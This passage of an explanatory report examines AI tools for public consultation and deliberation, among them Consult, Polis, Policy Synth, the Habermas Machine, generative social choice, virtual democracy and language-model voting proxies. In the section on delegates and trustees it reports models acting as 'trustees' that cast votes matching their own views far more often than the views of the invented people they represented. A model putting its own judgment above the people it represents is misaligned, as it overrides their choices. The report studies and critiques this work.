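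The Independent Water Commission received 50,114 responses, but 48,345 of them came through four campaigns. It merged campaign answers into the main analysis where the questions matched and treated the rest separately, including all 4,146 responses from two of the campaigns. Policy experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities individually, so Consult did only part of the work.

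The government expects the tool to save 75,000 days of work a year, worth £20 million. (The OECD gives this as 75,000 hours, but that would put the cost of an official at £267 an hour.)

### Testing a summary

An official can test an AI summary without knowing how the model works. Each claim in the summary should link to the comments behind it, and the simplest test is to read a random selection of those comments and check whether they support the claim. This catches invented and exaggerated claims, but it doesn't show what the summary left out.

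To find omissions, people have to read comments without seeing the tool's labels. A random sample of 300 comments has a 95 per cent chance of including a point made in 1 per cent of all comments, but only a 26 per cent chance of including one made in 0.1 per cent. It therefore makes sense to read every comment that the tool labelled "other" or "no reason given" as well. Staff can also add a few invented comments with unusual views, check whether those views reach the summary, and then delete the invented comments.

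Average accuracy is a poor measure of how well a tool finds rare views. Suppose ten out of 2,000 people make the same rare point, which the tool always misses, and each makes one other point, which it finds. Missing the rare point lowers the F1 score for each of the ten from 1 to 0.67, but it lowers the average over all 2,000 by less than 0.002.

The themes a model lists can also reflect its training data more than the public's replies. A language model has seen so many arguments about speed limits that it could write a plausible list without reading the replies. The council can check for this by asking the model for a list without showing it the replies, then comparing the two lists. If they are nearly the same, the council should look harder for local points, such as a particular junction. It can also repeat the whole analysis several times, with the comments in a different order and with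 a different model. A theme that turns up in only one run out of five should not lead the report. Makinson and colleagues report no test of this kind. Repetition may not catch every error, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistake every time.

### Grouping people by their votes

Polis, the older tool also written Pol.is, avoids some of these problems because participants judge the statements themselves. It works as follows:

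1. The organisers write some opening statements. Participants see statements one at a time, choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and can add their own. They cannot reply to each other.
2. The software builds a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, entering 1 for agreement, −1 for disagreement and 0 for a pass. It fills the gaps with the average vote on that statement.
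3. A method called principal component analysis finds the two directions in which people's votes differ most, and the software uses them to place everyone on a flat map.
4. A clustering method puts several centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its members, and repeats this until the groups settle. The software tries different numbers of groups and keeps the number that separates people best.
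5. The software lists the statements that set each group apart and those that every group tends to support.

Polis finds shared support by multiplying the rates of agreement in the different groups. If one group has 80 people and another has 20, a statement that 95 per cent of the large group and 20 per cent of the small one support has 80 per cent support overall, but scores only 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. A statement that 70 per cent of each group supports scores 0.49 and ranks higher. (The software also makes a small correction for groups with few votes.) Multiplying the rates protects minorities, but it also lets a small group hold back something that most people want. Choosing this score is therefore a value judgment, as is choosing a welfare function.

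The OECD describes several large uses of Polis, including a Finnish consultation in 2024 with over 18,000 participants and one in 2022 in which about 6,000 people commented on draft recommendations from Austria's climate assembly. Polis can therefore handle many people, but these figures don't measure whether its groups are accurate. The clustering produces groups even when opinion is spread evenly, so organisers should run it again on random halves of the participants and see whether the same groups appear. Polis also finds agreement only on statements that somebody has already written, while the Habermas Machine drafts new ones.

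### Engaged California and the people who reply

California launched its Engaged California programme with residents affected by the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. The California Office of Data and Innovation reports in *California wants to hear from you on AI* that the state invited more than 3,000 residents and received over 2,500 comments and 3,977 votes on policy options. The result was a plan built on five main needs. An opinion article by Marino and Weinberg instead reports more than 900 people, 1,300 comments and 19 options. The two accounts may cover different stages.

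Marino and Weinberg write that the plan is shaping decisions on burying power lines, fire-resistant building standards and faster permits. But a state recovering from a fire might well have done these things anyway. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) highlighted the use of AI to turn long comments into recommendations with links to the original comments. These links make an audit possible, but someone still has to check them and publish how many support the recommendations.

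A second round asked state employees how to make government more efficient. It drew 1,469 participants, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *State employees share ideas making California government more efficient* (2026), and 2,627 ideas, according to Industry Insider's *ODI Shares Results of Latest Engaged California Conversation*. A topic with 500 of those ideas would account for 19 per cent of the ideas but could involve up to 34 per cent of the participants, so a percentage means little unless readers know whether it refers to ideas or people.

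The larger problem with open consultations is self-selection, meaning that people decide whether to reply. Suppose that in a town of 10,000, 1,000 residents oppose the speed limit and 9,000 support it. If 20 per cent of the opponents reply but only 1 per cent of the supporters do, the council receives 200 replies against the limit and 90 in favour. A perfect summary would show that 69 per cent of respondents are opposed. None of the tests above would reveal the error, because it arises before the replies are summarised.

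The campaign groups 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage gathered over 28,000 people's views for the water review. 38 Degrees announced that the public was angry and wanted change. Replies to a campaign's survey are weak evidence about people who never saw it, though the claim may be true.

A council can compare the respondents to an open consultation with the census by age, income and neighbourhood. A match does not prove that they are typical, because the people who reply in each group may be those with the strongest feelings. A better check is to ask a random sample of residents one or two of the same questions. The open consultation is still worth running because it collects reasons and local knowledge that a short survey would miss.

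In California's third round, on AI and the economy, anyone could sign up and share ideas, and a smaller group chosen to reflect the state's workforce would then discuss them in live forums (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026). The smaller group can correct for an unusual mix of occupations among the people who signed up, but its agenda still comes from them. A bill in the California Legislature, *AB 2103*, proposed that the programme's annual reports include participants' demographics and what happened to earlier recommendations, which would help outsiders judge both problems.

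### From concerns to proposals

Once a government has a list of people's concerns, it still needs to find ways to address them. Policy Synth, a toolkit from the Citizens Foundation, uses language models to search the web for solutions. The models compare solutions two at a time, and a rating system borrowed from chess ranks them from the results. The software then combines and alters the best ones over many rounds. Unless people make some of the comparisons, the models alone determine which solutions are kept.

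*Using Artificial Intelligence to Accelerate Collective Intelligence* (Bjarnason, Gambrell and Lanthier-Welch, 2024) compared the output of the AI tool Policy Synth with that of human experts on two threats to American elections: misuse of the legal system and violence. The experts had met online and produced 14 recommendations on the first threat and 13 on the second. Policy Synth produced 65 solutions for each. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, then judged how much of each expert recommendation each solution covered. It found at least one full match for 8 of the 14 recommendations on the legal system and 10 of the 13 on violence.

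These results are weaker than they look. GPT-4 was told not to penalise solutions that went beyond the recommendation, which favours long and vague ones. It also graded generously, giving a full match to a proposal to lobby for new laws when the experts had recommended that professional bodies discipline lawyers who bring malicious cases. The 65 solutions contained far fewer than 65 different ideas, since 45 of those on the legal system fully matched the same recommendation, about protecting election offices from malicious lawsuits. None of the solutions covered even half of the experts' proposal to study how changes to freedom of information laws might harm public access.

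Bjarnason and colleagues describe this as a pilot rather than a robust experiment, and they plan to use human reviewers next. Policy Synth also suggested ideas the experts had not, including a legal defence fund for officials and mental health support for election workers. Measuring similarity to the experts' list cannot show whether these ideas are good.

The public had a clearer part in the process in New Jersey, where more than 2,200 workers voted on pairs of possible problems with AI at work. The votes produced a ranking of 96 problems, and Policy Synth then looked for responses, according to the Citizens Foundation (2024). This gives the people affected a say in what the software works on, but any bias in who voted carries over into the search for solutions.

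## Drafting a position that a divided group can accept

A count of themes shows a council how residents divide over the speed limit, but the council still has to adopt a text, and its wording can determine whether opponents will accept it. Human mediators often meet each side in private and then propose wording that everyone might accept. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that does this with language models. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 adults in the UK.

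### How the Habermas Machine works

The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question:

1. Opinions: each member of a group of about five privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average length is 65 words.
2. Candidates: a language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 possible group statements.
3. Predicted rankings: a second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the 16, based on what that member wrote.
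4. Simulated election: a voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
5. Real vote: the members rank these winners, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Critiques: each member privately writes what is wrong with it.
7. Revision: the system drafts again with the critiques in hand, the members vote again, and they finally choose between the original statement and the revised one.

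The first model learned from group statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the second learned from those participants' rankings. The second model gives each statement a score for each person, and the gap between two scores determines the chance that the person prefers one statement to the other. If statement A scores a and statement B scores b, the chance that the person prefers A is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ), which is 73 per cent for scores of 2 and 1.

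The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares options two at a time and can resolve a circle. The method also counts indirect wins, and an indirect win is only as strong as its weakest step. In the welfare budget example, rent support beats home care by way of training with a strength of 65, the smaller of the two majorities involved. That is more than the 60 votes for home care over rent support, so rent support wins. (Arrow's theorem still applies. If training dropped out, home care would win.)

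The Schulze method suits machine-written drafts because near-copies do not split the vote. If the model writes ten versions of a popular statement and one version of an unpopular one, plurality voting could divide the popular statement's support among its ten versions and let the unpopular one win. But the Schulze method gives minorities no special protection. If three members out of five rank the same draft first, that draft wins however the other two rank it.

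### Agreement and division in the experiments

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to be the mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the system's statement 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. Professional mediators might have done better.

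The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, and length affected the ratings. Participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people found them clearer and more informative. But its ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, the qualities a council would care about most.

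In three experiments with 1,692 people in total, participants chose the statement revised in response to their critiques over the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred the revised statement only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran a further experiment with 245 people. These groups wrote critiques, then ranked statements the system had generated using the critiques above statements it had generated without them.

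Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement by subtracting the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's. A four-one split scores 80 − 20 = 60 points, and an even split scores 0. Scores rose by about eight points on average after people used the system. This is equivalent to one person in every five groups changing sides and turning a three-two split into four-one, since that change adds 40 points to one group's score. In one experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

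Another 372 people rated each other's opinions without seeing any group statement, and their groups did not become less divided, so reading other people's opinions was not enough. In an exploratory analysis, groups also converged when the human mediator's statement won, so the AI may not have been essential. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from private mediation, whether a person or an AI does it.

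The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who reflected the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. It discussed nine questions in three one-hour sessions, without the usual expert testimony. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between slanted statements and changes of opinion. Their test could have missed a small effect, though, and a government using a system that can turn a minority into a majority on asylum would need to keep checking for slant.

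### How much weight the minority received

Groups disagreed at the start in 77 per cent of the rounds in the three main experiments. To see whose views the group statements reflected, the researchers used a language tool that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They used these numbers to place every opinion and group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", and estimated how much the minority's opinions shifted the statement towards their end of the line.

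The minority made up 29 per cent of a group on average, and its weight in the first statements was 0.29. After the critiques, its weight rose to 0.36. If the majority's opinions were at 1 on the line and the minority's at 0, the first statement would be at 0.71 and the revised one at 0.64. The weight probably rose because the first draft was closer to the majority's opinions, the minority objected, and the second draft moved towards the minority's.

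This is good evidence that the system didn't simply side with the majority, but the measure is rough. Where a person's written opinion fell on the line explained only 41 per cent of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed or disagreed. The line also measures a statement's position but not the reasons it gives. A draft could move from 0.71 to 0.64 by adding "in most cases" to the majority's position, without mentioning any of the minority's arguments.

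People's views tended to move towards the majority. In rounds that began with a disagreement, the majority grew 29 to 32 per cent of the time and the minority grew 20 to 26 per cent of the time. A council that used the system would therefore need to record opinions before and after the process, or it could mistake agreement it had helped to produce for agreement that already existed.

### Participation, equality and quality

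The political scientist James Fishkin argues that democratic processes struggle to combine broad participation, equal influence and thoughtful discussion. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) ask whether systems like the Habermas Machine could make this easier. They report no new experiment, but they openly acknowledge what the first ones left unresolved.

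The experiments used groups of at most five people, and a person can easily read five opinions. The system would be more useful if it could mediate between a thousand people. The follow-up paper suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level.

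This process could lose minority views. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 residents oppose the speed limit, three at each table. If each table's statement barely mentions their objection, the second stage begins with 100 statements that all favour the limit and no critiques from opponents. The council could guard against this by including the table's number of dissenters and their main objection with each statement it passes to the second stage.

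Equality among participants depends heavily on the model that predicts their rankings, because the simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements. If the model predicts someone's ranking incorrectly, that person's simulated vote goes to the wrong draft. Language models may make this mistake more often for people who write in non-standard English or another language. Tessler and colleagues propose showing participants their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes.

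The voting rule can also be changed. An earlier version of the system used social welfare functions, ranging from one that gave every member equal weight to one that counted only the most dissatisfied member. The designers switched to rankings partly because scores reward people who exaggerate how much they like or dislike a draft.

The original system does not check facts. If five people wrongly believe that the council keeps the money from speeding fines, the system may give them a well-written statement that repeats the error. The 2026 paper suggests adding an AI expert that answers participants' questions, or a coach that helps them express their views, but warns that either could steer people towards a conclusion. A council could reduce that risk by having both sides approve the briefing material beforehand.

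### A set of statements instead of one

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that produces a short list of statements, or slate, rather than a single statement. Each statement expresses one complete viewpoint and represents an equal share of the participants.

Suppose 100 residents would rate four statements about the speed limit from 0 (captures my view very poorly) to 6 (exceptionally well):

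| Statement | 60 supporters | 20 who want it only near schools | 20 opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streets should be safe and traffic should flow | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 mph on all residential streets | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 mph near schools only | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Keep 30 mph everywhere | 0 | 1 | 6 |

A mediator who wants to leave nobody unhappy would choose the statement about safe streets and flowing traffic. Everyone accepts it, but a councillor would learn nothing from it about the limit or about the fifth of residents who oppose any change. The statement that the most residents rank first also gives no sign of the opponents. A slate of five could instead have three statements for the supporters, perhaps giving different reasons, one for the residents who want the limit near schools, and one for the opponents. Everyone could then have a statement that they rate 6, and the slate would show roughly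 how large each camp is.

The method's guarantee is called balanced justified representation. With n participants and k statements, each statement represents n/k people, rounded up or down. A slate fails if at least n/k people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, while all of them rate their assigned statements below that level. In the example, n/k is 20. A slate without "Keep 30 mph everywhere" fails because all 20 opponents would rate that statement 6 and no other statement above 4.

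With only one statement, n/k is 100, so the guarantee applies only if the whole town would prefer the same alternative. A longer slate protects smaller groups, but three wheelchair users who object to speed humps could not count on a statement unless the slate had at least 34 statements. Even when a group qualifies, a slate can satisfy the guarantee if just one member of the group has a good enough statement.

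To build a slate, a language model looks for a statement that at least n/k people would rate highly. The procedure assigns that statement to the n/k people with the highest predicted ratings, sets them aside, and repeats the search with the rest. Fish and colleagues proved that the procedure always meets the guarantee if the model finds the best statements and predicts ratings perfectly. In practice, the model's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-level scale.

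The researchers tried the method on abortion policy, using the written views of 100 US residents to generate five statements. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported allowing it in cases of special hardship. Another 100 residents then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 raters to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of these raters, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

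A single request to GPT-4o for five representative statements did almost as well, with 78 people giving one of the top two ratings. The more elaborate method's main advantage is therefore that it comes with a standard outsiders can check. The researchers tested each slate by looking for groups that would have preferred a statement from the other. The largest such group had five people when they tested their own slate and nine when they tested GPT-4o's. A group of 20 would have violated the standard.

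*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a sequel with the same main title as the earlier paper, addresses two weaknesses. One is that a slate can mislead by giving unequal camps equal space. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite view, two statements of the same length make the group look evenly split. The sequel's method sets a total number of words and divides it in proportion to support, so the view held by nine people gets nine tenths of the text.

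The other weakness is that the original proof assumes a perfect model. Boehmer and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. If the model finds statements with only 80 per cent of the best achievable support, a group must be 1.25 times as large to be sure of protection (25 people instead of 20). If the model also misjudges each person's rating by up to one point, the group may get statements up to two points below the level it could have had.

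Their software scored higher than four simpler methods on three sets of drug reviews and on comments from 41 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky. But GPT-4o rated the results, not residents or patients, using different instructions from those used to write the slates. The researchers point out that the two sets of predicted ratings had a fairly low correlation, which makes the test more independent. It also means that at least one set must be a poor guide to what people think.

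### The case against aiming for agreement

Some critics object to the goal of the Habermas Machine more than to its performance. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) describes Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people speak for themselves and answer one another. On Volpe's reading, Habermas never wanted discussion to be organised to end in consensus, and the right kind of discussion requires a certain consensus to exist already.

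According to Zaghouani, Palomo Hernández argues that the system's target, training data and voting rule all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. The target clearly does, because a system rewarded for endorsement keeps a sentence that names a conflict only if people rank the draft higher with it than without it. The dangers Zaghouani lists include the loss of emotion and personal stories, and shallow agreement that ignores conflicts of values.

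People also never meet in this procedure, which frees them from pressure to please the group but gives them no chance to build trust or hear why a neighbour is angry. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM as a response to the 2024 experiments, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. This side matters more for a town whose residents have to go on living together than for a committee that only needs to agree on a text.

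The designers reply that common ground can consist of points that people accept for the purposes of a discussion, even if they don't share an opinion. A statement can also record that the group agrees on one thing but disagrees on another. People may endorse a statement because they think it came from a fair process. In the 2026 paper, the designers add that the drafts are proposals, which participants can criticise and reject.

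This shows that the method need not hide disagreement, though it may still tend to. The statements in the experiments typically took the form of shared beliefs, and the system was not separately rewarded for reporting a split. The outside panel's ratings for informativeness are some evidence that the statements were not bland in groups of five. The designers concede that, in larger groups, pursuing endorsement might produce short, bland statements.

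A council can avoid much of the problem by matching the method to the task. If it needs to know what residents think, a slate is better, because a single statement leaves out the information the council needs. If it has to adopt one text, a mediated draft makes more sense, preferably written after a slate has shown which views the text must reconcile.

### Judging a draft

An official who receives a draft should first ask for endorsement figures by group. Suppose 54 of 60 supporters of the speed limit endorse a draft and 14 of 40 opponents do. Then 65 per cent of the opponents do not endorse the text, even though the overall figure of 68 per cent looks like broad agreement. The groups should be based on the opinions people gave before they saw any draft, since some people will have changed sides by the end.

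High endorsement from both sides can still hide a disagreement if the wording is vague. The official can ask a few supporters and a few opponents, separately, what the council would do on a particular street if it followed the draft. If one side says the limit would fall to 20 and the other says it would stay at 30, they still disagree about the policy.

The people who refuse to endorse the draft are the best source on what is missing. Each can name the sentence they would change or the point they would add, and the official can check whether the next version deals with it. Fish and colleagues suggest a stricter check for slates, in which participants vote on one another's statements as well as the AI's. The slate should go forward only if the votes on participants' statements reveal no unrepresented group.

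With thousands of contributions, software can help to find omissions. Zaghouani proposes an erasure score, which compares each important critique with the part of the draft closest to it in meaning:

Erasure = sum over critiques of importance × (1 − closest similarity)

If two critiques each have an importance of 1 and their closest matches in the draft have similarities of 0.9 and 0.3, the score is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8, and most of it comes from the critique with the weaker match. Zaghouani has not yet tested the score on real deliberations. An obvious weakness is that the software may rate "the limit will delay buses" and "the limit will not delay buses" as very similar because they use almost the same words. Somebody still has to read the critiques with high scores and a sample of those with low ones.

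Zaghouani also proposes removing a contribution, generating the draft again and checking whether a particular clause disappears. The official should repeat this several times, because a language model can produce different wording from identical material. If removing all the opponents' contributions leaves the draft much the same, their views had little influence on it. The council can then send the draft back for revision, or print the opponents' objection beside it in their own words.

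## Predicting the choices of people who do not take part

A slate or a mediated draft reflects only the people who contributed to it. In the town where 290 of 10,000 residents replied to the consultation, the council would learn nothing from either about the other 9,710. An AI representative, which predicts or casts a person's vote, could provide some of this missing information. Researchers have tried this for people who take part once but cannot vote on every later decision, and for people who never take part.

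### Virtual democracy and the food-donation system

Virtual democracy starts with people answering sample questions, usually by choosing between two options. Software fits a model of each person's preferences to that person's answers. When a new case comes up, each model ranks the options and a voting rule combines the rankings.

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that finds volunteers to drive surplus food from shops and caterers to shelters, food pantries and similar organisations. Dispatchers chose who received each donation, and each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations on a busy day. They often chose for convenience, so 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted to spread the food more evenly, but its staff were unsure how much extra driving that was worth.

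The participants were three staff members, six donors, eight recipient organisations and six volunteers (counting one couple as a single volunteer). Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in travel time, local poverty, size, weeks since their last donation and a few other factors. For each participant, the software found the weights on these factors that best explained their answers.

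Suppose one volunteer's weights are −2 for travel time and 3 for poverty, with both factors on a scale from 0 to 1. Shelter X is close by (0.25) in an area with little poverty (0.2), so it scores −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1. Shelter Y is further away (0.5) in a poorer area (0.5), so it scores −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. People don't always answer consistently, so the model adds random variation to each score. Before this variation, Y scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 more than X. With the amount of variation assumed in *Social Choice and AI*, Procaccia's (2026) lecture on the system he helped to design, the chance that the volunteer prefers Y is the share of a standard normal curve below 0.4, or 66 per cent.

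Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand. Fifteen people completed both a hand-written rule and a model that the software learned from their answers to comparisons, then picked the one that represented them better without knowing which was which. Lee and colleagues report that ten chose the learned model. One man chose his own rule, although it predicted only 76 per cent of his answers to new questions and the learned model predicted 90 per cent. He thought policy should come from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers. One staff member prioritised travel time in her answers to the comparisons, but poverty and income in the rule she wrote. Accuracy is measured against answers to comparisons, so it can't show whether those answers or her rule reflected her real preference.

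The system combined the rankings with a Borda count. All but one of the participants thought that votes should depend on people's roles, and on average they gave 46 per cent of the voting power to staff, 24 per cent to recipients, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Each staff member therefore had about 15 votes out of 100, and each donor had fewer than two. A dispatcher saw the top twelve organisations and made the final choice. Almost all the participants welcomed this, and one staff member pointed out that a computer would not know which organisation loves peaches and bakes them into pies.

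Lee and colleagues then ran the system on 1,760 past donations. The Gini coefficient of donations across organisations fell from 0.68 under the dispatchers to 0.42, and the median trip fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. The half of the organisations that received the fewest donations got about 20 per cent of the total instead of 5. The median poverty rate in the recipients' neighbourhoods rose from 18.3 to 21.6 per cent.

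The more even distribution is weak evidence for virtual democracy in particular, because choosing recipients at random gave a Gini coefficient of 0.32. Dispatchers tended to remember organisations they had used recently, and any software with the full list would have corrected this. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that the participants' views mattered, since random choice would not favour those areas. But this was a simulation, and it did not compare the system with a simple rule the charity could have written on its own.

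The project did not model the views of the people who eat the food. Lee and colleagues explain that these people rarely knew where the food came from and that the charity did not have their contact details, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. All but one of the participants were white. Using a model to apply participants' views thousands of times does not correct for who was chosen to take part.

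Majority voting among the models can also leave a minority with no influence. If 60 participants always want the nearest recipient and 40 always want the poorest, every donation goes to the nearest. Some designers skip the vote and average everyone's weights into a single model, but *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) raises concerns about the fairness of that too. Unlike a single election, a system that makes many decisions can let the 40 have their way in about 40 per cent of cases. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) pursues the same kind of proportionality with one collective set of weights. Building a separate model for each person requires many answers from them. In the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare, each respondent made only 13 comparisons, so the 2023 study had to use one model per country.

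### How prediction errors change a result

The designers of the food system chose the Borda count partly because it withstands errors in the predicted rankings. Roughly, under a theorem Procaccia presents, prediction errors are unlikely to reverse the order of two options whose Borda scores clearly differ under people's true rankings. The theorem assumes that errors are random and that a predicted ranking is less likely the more pairs of options it puts in the wrong order. It therefore does not cover a predictor that misjudges one side more often than the other.

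Suppose 400 of a town's 1,000 citizens vote on two options, 220 for A and 180 for B. The 600 who do not vote would have split 270 for A and 330 for B, so B would have won with full turnout. The town uses a model to predict the missing votes.

| Predictor's errors | Votes for A | Votes for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 490 | 510 | B |
| Wrong about 10% of each side | 496 | 504 | B |
| Wrong about 5% of A's supporters and 15% of B's | 526 | 474 | A |
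| Wrong about 20% of each side | 502 | 498 | A |

The predictors in the second and third rows have almost the same overall error, 10 and 10.5 per cent, so a supplier could truthfully advertise either as about 90 per cent accurate. In the second row, the model wrongly predicts B for 27 people who prefer A, and A for 33 who prefer B, so most of the errors cancel. In the third, about 14 errors go one way and 50 the other. Equal error rates on both sides can also change the result if they are high enough, because they pull the predicted votes towards an even split and shrink the absent citizens' majority. In this example, the wrong option wins once the model is wrong about more than one person in six on each side.

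Lopsided errors are likely in practice. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) found that language models predicted people's choices between pairs of options more accurately when those people described themselves as younger, liberal and more educated. If B's supporters are mostly older people who left school early, the town should expect a result closer to the third row than the second.

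An official can check for this by asking a random sample of the absent citizens how they would vote, then calculating the error rate separately for each side. In a typical sample of 200, the third predictor would wrongly move about 12 more people to A than to B. That scales up to 36 votes among all 600 absent citizens, and moving those votes from A back to B restores the true result of 490 to 510. Because of sampling error, the corrected total would typically be off by about 11 votes. If the town ignored the model and scaled up the 200 answers alone, the total would typically be off by about 17. Using the model is therefore more accurate than an ordinary poll, but neither method is precise enough for a contest that would be tied if ten people changed their votes.

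### Language models that vote for absent citizens

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI Voting*, tested whether language models could replace missing ballots. They used survey answers and real votes from three US national elections and from City Idea, a 2023 project in which residents of Aarau, Switzerland, decided how to spend part of the city's budget. For each voter, a model received a profile covering details such as age, education, politics and favourite kinds of project, and filled in a ballot. The researchers compared the model's ballot with the voter's own by counting how many pairs of options both put in the same order.

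Agreement between the models' choices and people's averaged 82.3 per cent in the US elections, which had two options. It was 27 per cent in a survey with five Aarau projects and only 5 per cent in the actual vote, which had 33 projects. The models also changed their choices more than people did when the ballot format changed, for example from approving projects to dividing points among them. Human choices matched across formats about 97 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for GPT-3.5, the language model that predicted individual votes best. An older kind of neural network predicted votes slightly better than any of the language models.

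Leaving out people's preferences about types of project from the profile reduced agreement by 18.1 per cent, while leaving out their political interests reduced it by only 3.5 per cent. A city that wants to predict votes on projects should therefore ask people which types of project, such as playgrounds, they prefer.

The predictions were much more accurate for the set of winning projects than for individual ballots, particularly under some voting rules. Cities usually fund the most popular project, then the next, until the money runs out. Under the method of equal shares, which Aarau used, each voter controls an equal part of the budget, which can go only to projects they supported. Suppose 100 voters each control €1,000 of a €100,000 budget. The usual rule funds an €80,000 sports hall if it has 55 supporters and no other project has more. Under equal shares, those 55 people can't afford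 the hall because they control only €55,000, but 40 people who want a €15,000 playground have enough to fund it.

This helps explain why equal shares can work despite bad predictions. The playground needs only 15 supporters who still have their money, so a model could miss 25 of the 40 without changing the result. Under the usual rule, by contrast, if the sports hall is competing with a concert hall that has 53 supporters, two mistaken ballots could redirect most of the budget. Majumdar and colleagues found that the winners under equal shares and a similar proportional rule matched the human result 68.8 per cent of the time on average, 30.7 per cent better than under the usual rule. Equal shares funds more projects, which makes agreement easier, but it still had a lead of 21.4 per cent when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners.

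Some of this stability has little to do with AI. Even when 80 per cent of voters abstained and nobody replaced them, equal shares kept 84 per cent of the winning projects. A rule whose result barely changes when most ballots are missing will also be little affected by inaccurate ones. Equal shares cannot help with a yes-or-no question like the choice between A and B, because there is no budget to divide.

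The researchers also examined people who seemed likely to abstain because of low political engagement, poor digital skills or distrust of institutions. AI ballots recovered more of the lost accuracy when these people were missing than when random voters were. With the method of equal shares, for example, replacing 94 of 126 missing low-engagement voters recovered up to 50 per cent more. However, everyone in the data had actually voted. The researchers identified likely abstainers from their survey answers and deleted their ballots. People who really abstain may differ from voters who resemble them, and they rarely fill in the surveys used to build the profiles.

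The main models in these experiments, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B, are now several generations old. Newer models may well do better, although in a quick test on the five-project survey, the more advanced GPT-4 Turbo gave nearly the same answers as GPT-3.5. Even a better model can't predict a preference that is unrelated to anything in the person's profile.

### Delegates and trustees

Accuracy is the right test only if a representative should vote as the person they represent would. Political theorists call such a representative a delegate, as opposed to a trustee, who uses their own judgment about what is best. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgment to their opinion would betray them.

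Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tried both roles with two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. GPT-4o invented 100 Americans with varied backgrounds. As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote on a policy. As trustees, they estimated how much the person would benefit from a "yes" and from a "no", in the short and the long term, and the researchers combined the estimates:

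Benefit = α × short-term benefit + (1 − α) × long-term benefit

For example, suppose a "yes" is worth 40 in the short term and 80 in the long term, and a "no" is worth 60 and 50. The trustee votes "yes" if α is below 0.6 and "no" if it is above. (A second version added up the benefits over six five-year periods, giving less weight to later ones.)

The researchers also asked each model for its own view of each policy. On contested issues, trustees that gave most weight to the long term voted in line with the model's own view more often than delegates did. Agreement rose from 63 to 83 per cent for GPT-4o and from 57 to 72 per cent for Claude Sonnet. Across the four models, average support for more immigration to the US rose from 59 to 92 per cent. If the town's 600 absent citizens had representatives like these, changing the instructions would move about 200 votes even if no citizen changed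 their mind.

The change was greatest for people whose politics differed most from the models' mostly liberal leanings. Votes cast on behalf of invented Republicans matched the model's view 19 per cent of the time when the models acted as delegates and nearly 62 per cent when they acted as trustees. For Democrats the figure fell slightly, from 92 to 86 per cent. Some issues were exceptions, such as the minimum wage, on which Claude Sonnet moved away from its own view.

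Fulay and colleagues see a benefit from trustees on issues where experts broadly agree. For instance, support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 to nearly 100 per cent. But the models' own positions matched the experts' on every such issue, so the experiment can't show whether the trustees reasoned well about people's interests or just repeated the model's position. And because the voters were invented, nobody could tell whether a trustee had served them well.

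### Habermolt

Most of this work simulates representation after the fact. Habermolt, a public website, lets people hand over their part in a live discussion to an AI agent. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe how it works:

1. The agent interviews its user and keeps written notes on the user's views.
2. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges its notes sufficient.
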